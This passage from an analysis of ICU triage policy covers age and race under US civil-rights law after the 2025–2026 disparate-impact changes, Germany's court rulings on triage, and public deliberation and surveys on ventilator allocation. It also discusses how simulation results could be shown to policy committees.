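The Age Discrimination Act has an exception that the laws on race lack. A programme may take age into account where this is necessary to its normal operation or to an objective set by statute. A regulation, 45 CFR 91.13, sets four conditions for using this exception. Age must stand in for some other characteristic, the programme must need to measure that characteristic, age must be a reasonable measure of it, and measuring it directly in each person must be impractical.

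There is a good case that the score Hermsen and colleagues built from age and SOFA meets the first three. Age is a proxy for the chance of survival, which a triage team needs to know if it wants to save the most lives, and age predicted death in their data. An opponent could dispute the fourth by saying that doctors can assess each patient's frailty and organ function, and the hospital would answer that nobody has time to do so reliably in a surge. The hospital's case would be stronger if its own records showed that age still predicted death after the score had accounted for everything else staff could measure.

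A "fair innings" rule fails the first condition because it treats the number of years a person has lived as important in itself. Using age to break ties is doubtful for the same reason, unless the hospital can show that the younger patient is more likely to survive. States that removed age after 2020 may have gone further than the law required, but no court seems to have ruled on a score like this one.

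### Race after the July 2026 rule

The Department of Justice (2025) removed the ban on unequal effects from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and HHS announced on 23 July 2026 that it had done the same. The HHS rule took effect immediately, and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that the public had no chance to comment beforehand. HHS argues that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged hospitals to balance patients by race. Its civil rights director, Paula Stannard, said the department would not press hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic."

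Rosenbaum, a health law professor, calls the legal argument made by HHS and the Justice Department a misrepresentation. The statute bans "discrimination" without limiting the ban to intentional discrimination. She also points out that the officials who wrote the first regulations knew what Congress had just debated.

The immediate loss for triage is smaller than the dispute suggests. Patients have been unable to sue over unequal effects under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001, so only federal officials could enforce the ban on such effects. The triage cases HHS describes concerned disability and age, which Title VI does not cover. But hospitals have lost a reason to check whether their scores disadvantage Black patients, and to look for a better score if they do.

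HHS will still pursue intentional discrimination and will treat statistical gaps as one piece of evidence for it. Section 1557 may also ban neutral rules with unequal effects, since the July rule changed only the Title VI regulations. Rosenbaum considers that ban a core feature of section 1557, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, describes a case that might have settled it for disability. People with HIV challenged an insurance plan that required them to get their medicines by post, which meant losing contact with a pharmacist and possibly their privacy, but the Court dismissed the case without deciding the question.

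The July rule also deleted a clause that let hospitals give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately, according to LeadingAge. A hospital that adopted the race-based version of the equity weight Riviello and colleagues suggest can no longer rely on that clause. It would also have to consider current enforcement, since HHS (2026) found in September that admissions at Duke's medical school violated both Title VI and section 1557.

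After these changes, a hospital that raised the SOFA cut-off for Black patients by two points, as Miller and colleagues did in their analysis, would have to defend treating patients differently by race, while a hospital that left the score's error uncorrected would face almost no legal risk over race. The safest correction is one that applies to everyone, such as capping creatinine points for any patient with known kidney disease or using a better calibrated score.

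### Neighbourhood and the reasons for using it

American civil rights law does not protect people by income or address, but using a neighbourhood index could still be illegal because HHS says that section 1557 also bans discrimination through proxies for protected traits such as race. Hospitals need not track down every variable that indirectly measures race, but they should be careful with tools known to contain one.

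Much therefore depends on why a hospital chose the index. The University of Pittsburgh justified its index partly by unjust living conditions and partly by the scores' error against Black patients. The first reason applies to poor patients of any race. A patient from a richer area who lost a bed could cite the second as evidence that the hospital was using addresses in place of race. Since the index does little to correct that error, a hospital would lose little by relying on the first reason alone.

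### Dialysis ratings without race

A hospital can leave race out of a score and still keep it in the records. Medicare went further in July 2025, when it stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including one for patients starting treatment for kidney failure. In a study that Brown University reported in November 2026, researchers estimated how this could affect dialysis centres' ratings. They rated 6,895 centres on records from 2017 to 2020, once with race and ethnicity in the formula and once without.

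Removing race and ethnicity moved 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients into a better category. It also improved the ratings of nearly 22% of the centres with the most disadvantaged patients and lowered those of about 15% of the centres with fewer disadvantaged patients.

The direction implies that the full formula expected fewer deaths among Black patients than among otherwise similar patients. Suppose 18 patients die at a centre where most patients are Black. The centre looks worse than average if the formula with race expects 16 deaths, but better than average if the formula without race expects 19.

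Without race and ethnicity in the formula, the gap in ratings between centres with many disadvantaged patients and those with few almost disappeared. That could be an improvement if the old ratings penalised centres for taking such patients, but it could also hide centres where Black patients die who would have lived elsewhere. To distinguish these possibilities, analysts would need to run both formulas on current patients, which is impossible if the forms no longer record race and no other source supplies it. The missing data would also weaken the statistical evidence of intentional discrimination that HHS says it will still consider.

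### Germany

In Germany, people with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that nothing protected them if intensive care beds ran short. In an order of 16 December 2021, the court held that parliament had breached the constitutional ban on disadvantaging people because of disability by making no provision for such shortages, and told it to act without delay. The court accepted that doctors may rank patients by their chance of surviving the current illness, but it worried that doctors under pressure would treat a disability as a sign of a poor prognosis.

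Parliament responded in late 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. Doctors could allocate beds only by "current and short-term" probability of survival, and could count a comorbidity only if it substantially reduced that probability. The act excluded disability, age, frailty, quality of life and longer-term life expectancy, listing them as examples of criteria that do not affect short-term survival. The American records contradict that claim about age. A German hospital could not have used the score with age, but an American one might be able to defend using it.

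The act also forbade taking a bed from one patient to give it to another. The simulations of New York's rule depend on this kind of reallocation, because nearly all the rationing in them happened at reassessment. The worked example from the Bronx model also depends on it, because a new patient was worth a trial on a ventilator only because doctors could end the trial.

Intensive care and emergency doctors then challenged the act. In an order of 23 September 2025, published on 4 November, the court declared the triage rules void. It found that they interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to make them. Parliament's power over infectious diseases covers measures to fight a disease, and these rules dealt only with the consequences of a pandemic for hospitals. The court therefore did not decide whether short-term survival was the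 right criterion or whether excluding age was justified. The 2021 order still requires protection for disabled patients, but the sixteen German states are now responsible for rules of this kind.

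## What has the public said, and how can simulation inform its choice?

The law rules out some triage scores and leaves states and hospitals to choose among the rest. The patients whom a score would rank have a claim to a say in that choice, and researchers and officials have sought the public's views mainly through surveys and public deliberation. A survey can reach thousands of people, but they answer alone, within minutes, and often know little about the subject. In public deliberation, organisers bring people together for several hours or more, give them information, let them question experts and argue with one another, and then ask for their views. This reaches far fewer people, and those who give up half a day for it may be unusual, but they answer after hearing the other side.

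### The Maryland forums

The best-known American deliberation on ventilators took place in Maryland between 2012 and 2014. A team led by Johns Hopkins University began with a pilot of nearly 70 residents at two five-hour meetings, one in affluent Howard County and the other in inner Baltimore, where more than a quarter of families live below the poverty line. Krisberg (2014) reports that the organisers asked participants to imagine that a severe flu pandemic had overwhelmed the state's intensive care. They then asked what to do when there are too few ventilators, and whether doctors may ever move a ventilator from one patient to another when both would die without it.

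Many participants at first thought it was morally unacceptable to take a ventilator away. By the end, about half had changed their minds because they saw that reallocation would probably save more lives, though many still worried that bias would influence the decisions. Their views matter for rules like New York's, which depend on reallocation. Daugherty Biddison (2014) adds in *The Community Speaks* that people's experience of where they lived shaped much of their ethical reasoning.

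The full project held 15 half-day forums with 324 people (Biddison, Gwon and Schoch-Spana (2018), in *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters*). Members of the public met separately from health or disaster professionals. Trained facilitators led small groups through six ethical principles, and participants took a survey before and after the discussion. *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a British study that reviews earlier work, reports that forum participants thought it important to save both the most lives and the most years of life. New York's Task Force had chosen only to save the most lives, and Massachusetts largely gave up the aim of saving the most years of life after protests in 2020. Biddison and colleagues concluded that the views of the public and front-line clinicians "sometimes diverge from expert guidance in important ways".

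Researchers later repeated the exercise in Central Texas. In San Antonio, an expert presented the flu scenario, groups of four to eight people discussed the principles, and one member of each group put its questions to a panel of health professionals before a second discussion. Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2020) found in *Influence of Community and Culture* that fairness was the overriding concern in both Maryland and Texas, but that Texans more readily treated family as a central consideration. A committee that based another state's rule on Maryland's conclusions could therefore miss something people there care about.

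### What surveys found

The pandemic prompted larger surveys. *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Buckwalter and Peterson, 2020) reports three online experiments with 1,868 American residents, run in April and May 2020. In the first, each person read about one hospital policy and rated it from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The table gives the average ratings from the 440 of 622 participants who understood the scenario.

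| Who gets treatment first | Enough for everyone | Not enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sickest | 5.73 | 5.10 |
| Those with the best chance of recovery, to save the most lives | 5.36 | 4.59 |
| Those who arrive first | 5.08 | 3.50 |
| Those who contribute most to society | 3.38 | 2.23 |

People approved of saving the most lives when resources are scarce, but they approved slightly more of treating the sickest first. The two policies can assign a ventilator to different patients, because the sickest are often the least likely to survive. Each person saw only one policy, so nobody had to choose between them.

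In the second experiment, participants agreed with letting patients keep a ventilator once they had it. Many people in Maryland also held this view at first, but about half of the Marylanders dropped it after several hours of discussion.

The third experiment tested support for saving the most lives when doing so puts a particular group at a disadvantage. Support varied, and people agreed more with a policy that gave members of different groups the same priority if this reduced the disadvantage for people of colour.

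In *Race and resource allocation*, Kappes, Zohny and colleagues (2022) got a less egalitarian answer from 2,580 American and British adults, about half of whom answered questions on ventilators. Of these, 72% chose a patient with a 50% chance of survival over one with a 40% chance. When a White patient and a patient from a racial minority had equal chances, 69% chose to toss a coin, 15% chose the minority patient and 16% the White patient. When the minority patient's chance was 10 percentage points lower, only 12% gave that patient the ventilator, although the researchers had just reminded everyone of the racial gap in COVID-19 deaths.

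In Britain, 22% of ethnic minority respondents chose the minority patient with the lower chance of survival, compared with 7% of White respondents, but 63% of the minority respondents chose the White patient, who was more likely to live. These percentages are consistent with a group of only about 86 minority respondents. The American sample included just 114 Black respondents, half of whom would have seen the ventilator questions, which is too few to learn much about how views differ among Black Americans. A better design is to recruit extra people from each minority, as *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* did for a national survey in September 2024.

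The two surveys' results differ partly because their questions were different. Buckwalter and Peterson asked whether a hospital's policy was a good one, while Kappes and colleagues asked which patient should live. Someone could, without contradiction, dislike a policy that keeps putting Black patients last and still choose to save whichever of two patients is more likely to survive. Neither team told respondents how many more patients would die over a whole surge under equal priority, or how many people in each group would survive.

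Surveys also found preferences that planners would hesitate to adopt. When Kappes and colleagues described two patients with equal chances, one obese and one of healthy weight, 41% chose the patient of healthy weight and about 13% the obese one. Respondents tended to see obesity as something people control, so many seem to have been penalising patients for it. That differs from giving chronically ill patients lower priority because their illness makes them less likely to survive. People were more cautious about disability. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, about 40% chose to toss a coin between patients with different types or degrees of disability, twice the share in an earlier survey about newborn babies.

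In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, 525 British adults could name any feature. The ones they most often thought relevant were age, general health, prospect of recovery, having dependants and the severity of COVID-19 symptoms. None of the eight rules on the New York simulation platform takes dependants into account.

### Oregon's committee

Oregon let members of the public help write the rule itself. After dropping its old standards in September 2020, the state set up a 25-person advisory committee that included doctors, ethicists, hospital managers and people from disability, ageing, tribal and immigrant organisations. The committee met from May 2022 to June 2023, and a subcommittee of seven met nine more times to work through the options.

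The Oregon Resource Allocation Advisory Committee (2023) did not reach a consensus. In a final survey, 16 members recommended specific criteria, which a hospital could combine.

| Criterion | Members recommending it (of 16) | Members opposing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians' estimate of survival to hospital discharge | 14 | none recorded |
| Priority for disadvantaged patients | 11 | 2 (to a weighted lottery) |
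| Priority by occupation | 7 | 2 (to favouring people who can save others) |
| Priority for younger patients | 3 | 6 |
| SOFA | 2 | 7 |

Most members wanted to rank patients by their chance of survival, but many rejected the score that American protocols normally use to estimate it. That left the estimate to doctors' judgement, which members worried would be biased or would differ from one hospital to another. They also objected to one proposal because its middle group covered everyone with a chance of survival between 11% and 89%.

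Members asked whether an address is enough to show that someone has suffered an injustice, and what would happen to marginalised people living in affluent areas. They also asked how hospitals could keep staff trained for a process they might use once in ten years. Some said putting the young first would offend cultures that honour their elders, while one believed most older Oregonians would put their grandchildren first. Another pointed out that age over 65 was among the strongest predictors of death from COVID-19 in hospital, so age might belong in the estimate of survival. Hermsen and colleagues later made the same argument with data.

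Few people outside the committee took part. Oregon invited public comment on the options in 12 languages for five weeks, and the Oregon Health Authority's *Public Input Regarding Crisis Care Triage Options* (2023) reports 21 comments.

In August 2024 Oregon published a draft rule that does not use SOFA. Under the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Crisis Care Guidance draft* (2024), a triage team estimates each patient's chance of surviving in hospital and puts the patient in one of four groups: 90% or more, 50–89%, 11–49%, and under 10%. If a group has more patients than beds, those already in a bed keep it, and the others enter a lottery weighted by neighbourhood. If people from the most deprived areas are dying at three times the rate of people from the least deprived, they get three times the weight.

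Tripling a patient's weight in a lottery less than triples their chance of winning. Suppose four patients tie for one bed, and one has a weight of 3 while the others each have a weight of 1. The first patient has a 3 in 6 chance and each of the others has a 1 in 6 chance, whereas an ordinary lottery would give everyone a 1 in 4 chance.

The committee did not see a simulation until it met again on 5 September 2024, when the public had eight days left to comment on the draft. Two researchers, Parker and Lyons, presented a model that predicts survival, along with Monte Carlo results for several protocols, which are averages over many runs of a simulated shortage with different random draws. The Oregon Health Authority's *Crisis Care Guidance* page has the slides and agenda for that meeting but no summary of the discussion, though it has summaries for most earlier meetings. There is therefore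 no official public account of what members asked about the simulation or whether it changed anyone's mind. They had made their recommendations 14 months earlier, choosing among the criteria without such figures.

The state published the final guidance in December 2024. The changes that the Oregon Health Authority's *Public Input Summary* lists came mainly from comments about disability:

- Hospitals should not routinely use the coma scale that SOFA relies on, because it can penalise disabled people.
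- The triage team should include an expert on disability.
- Patients can appeal orally as well as in writing.
- The lottery uses national rather than state rankings of deprivation, since Oregon's hospitals also treat people from other states.

The list does not include a prediction model, though the state promised to follow new research. Hospitals may also use their own triage tool if it complies with the state's equity principles and the law.

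Two doctors from the committee, Molly Osborne and Prasanna Krishnasamy, still wanted the rule tested. With colleagues, they called in *Avian Flu* (2025) for simulation exercises outside a crisis, which may mean staff drills as much as computer runs. Their co-presenter Jaime Fair, an intensive care doctor in Eugene, doubted that a short-staffed hospital could assemble the recommended triage team of seven or eight. Fair also warned that many Oregonians explicitly reject the guidance's emphasis on diversity and equity, and asked for more rural voices. A committee can be diverse in race, age and disability and still leave out a large part of the state's political opinion.

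### How to show people the results

Suppose a state put the earlier example of 100 beds to such a committee before it chose a rule. Groups A and B have 100 patients each, and an illness that cuts the chance of surviving from 80% to 60% is more common in B. Members could then compare rules in a table like this:

| Rule | Survivors in A | Survivors in B | All survivors | People with the illness who get a bed |
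| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 36 | 34 | 70 | 50 of 100 |
| People without the illness first | 48 | 32 | 80 | none of 100 |
| 50 beds for each group, people without the illness first | 40 | 38 | 78 | 10 of 100 |
| Lottery in which each person in B has three times the weight | 23 | 46 | 69 | 54 of 100 |

The table reports numbers of people rather than AUCs or odds ratios, which most of the public would have to learn about before they could use them. Sorting the rows by total survivors would suggest that the top row is the right answer, so they are in a different order.

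Ranking by illness saves ten more people than the lottery, but the last column shows that it gives people with the illness no chance of a bed, which the survivor counts don't reflect. Someone who has the illness would want to know that before voting for the rule.

The last row uses Oregon's kind of tie-breaker, with B as the deprived neighbourhoods. B gets about 68 of the beds, and the total number of survivors falls by less than one compared with the ordinary lottery. Members who expected the weighting to lose many lives, or none, could see roughly how many it loses here. They would also see that Oregon's rule treats all 200 patients as tied, because survival chances of 80% and 60% both fall in its 50% to 89% group, so it would never reach the 80 survivors in the second row.

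These numbers are averages over many simulated surges, and people should also be told how much surges can differ. On average, the ranking leaves B with two fewer survivors than the lottery, but in roughly one surge in four it would leave B with more, by luck. A committee would therefore give the difference of two too much weight if it treated it as certain. The difference of ten in total survivors would almost always favor the same method.

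Members would have to make value judgments that a simulation cannot settle, such as whether saving ten more lives justifies saving two fewer people in B, and whether a rule may leave people with the illness no chance of a bed. Whether B deserves extra beds may depend on why more people in B are ill, which simulating a surge cannot establish. Members would also have to choose which groups to show, because dividing the same 200 patients into old and young, or disabled and not disabled, could make a different rule look unfair.

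People also need to see total lives saved alongside the results for each group. Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt (2023), in *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity*, point out that in Bhavani and colleagues' simulation, the lottery was the rule with no significant racial gap in survival, but it also saved the fewest lives. Treating the youngest first saved more Black patients than the lottery did. Someone who saw only the gaps between groups might have chosen the lottery to help Black patients, even though more of them would have died.

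### Objections to using simulation

The Oregon committee agreed that no approach to triage is neutral and that even seemingly objective medical data involve value judgements. A table of survivors can also distract people from things that cannot be counted, such as a disabled person's fear of being turned away or a community's trust in its hospital. Organisers can reduce this risk by having people discuss principles and record their views before they see any figures, then asking for their views again afterwards. The Maryland researchers similarly asked for people's views before and after discussion. Leaving the figures out would not make the choice more principled. Buckwalter and Peterson's respondents changed their ratings when they learned who would lose, which suggests that people want their principles to take account of consequences.

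The people who build a simulation choose which rules it includes, and a committee can compare only the rules it is shown. Oregon's committee had this problem without any simulation. Some members thought doctors and hospital administrators had too much influence. State officials had attached warnings to SOFA and to priority for the young. Some members said the warnings biased the responses, while others were upset that these options were listed at all. One of the committee's expert advisers, Harald Schmidt, had publicly criticised New Jersey's framework. Several members regretted never getting to invent something new.

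Modellers can reduce this problem by meeting participants twice. At the first meeting, participants could propose rules and name the groups they want results for, and at the second they could look at the results. If British respondents think dependants matter, a modeller can add them as a tie-breaker, provided hospitals record them, and report how many lives would be lost as a result. This takes more time than a single evening presentation, and it has to happen before the state drafts its rule. Publishing the code would let people who distrust the modellers run their own version.

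The third difficulty is that a total can depend on an assumption that people have not noticed, such as the number of beds. Molina, Cash and colleagues (2021), in *Applying crisis standards of care to critically ill patients*, took the 211 patients in intensive care at a Boston hospital on its busiest day of April 2020 and applied New York's rule and two versions of the Massachusetts rule. With 50 beds, Hispanic patients had significantly higher odds of getting a bed under all three rules. With 100 beds, their odds were significantly higher only under the revised Massachusetts rule, which about doubled them. A committee that saw only the 50-bed results would think that New York's rule favoured Hispanic patients, but the 100-bed results show no clear effect of that rule. The researchers deliberately did not estimate survival, so the results don't show which rule would save more people.

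The remedy is to show the same table for different numbers of beds and different guesses about how many people survive without a bed. This can easily become too much for readers. Oregon's members complained that the 2023 document on triage options was long and too hard for someone with a sixth-grade reading level, and it contained far less arithmetic than a set of simulations would. Modellers should therefore check which assumptions change the order of the rules, show the public only those, and put the rest in an appendix.
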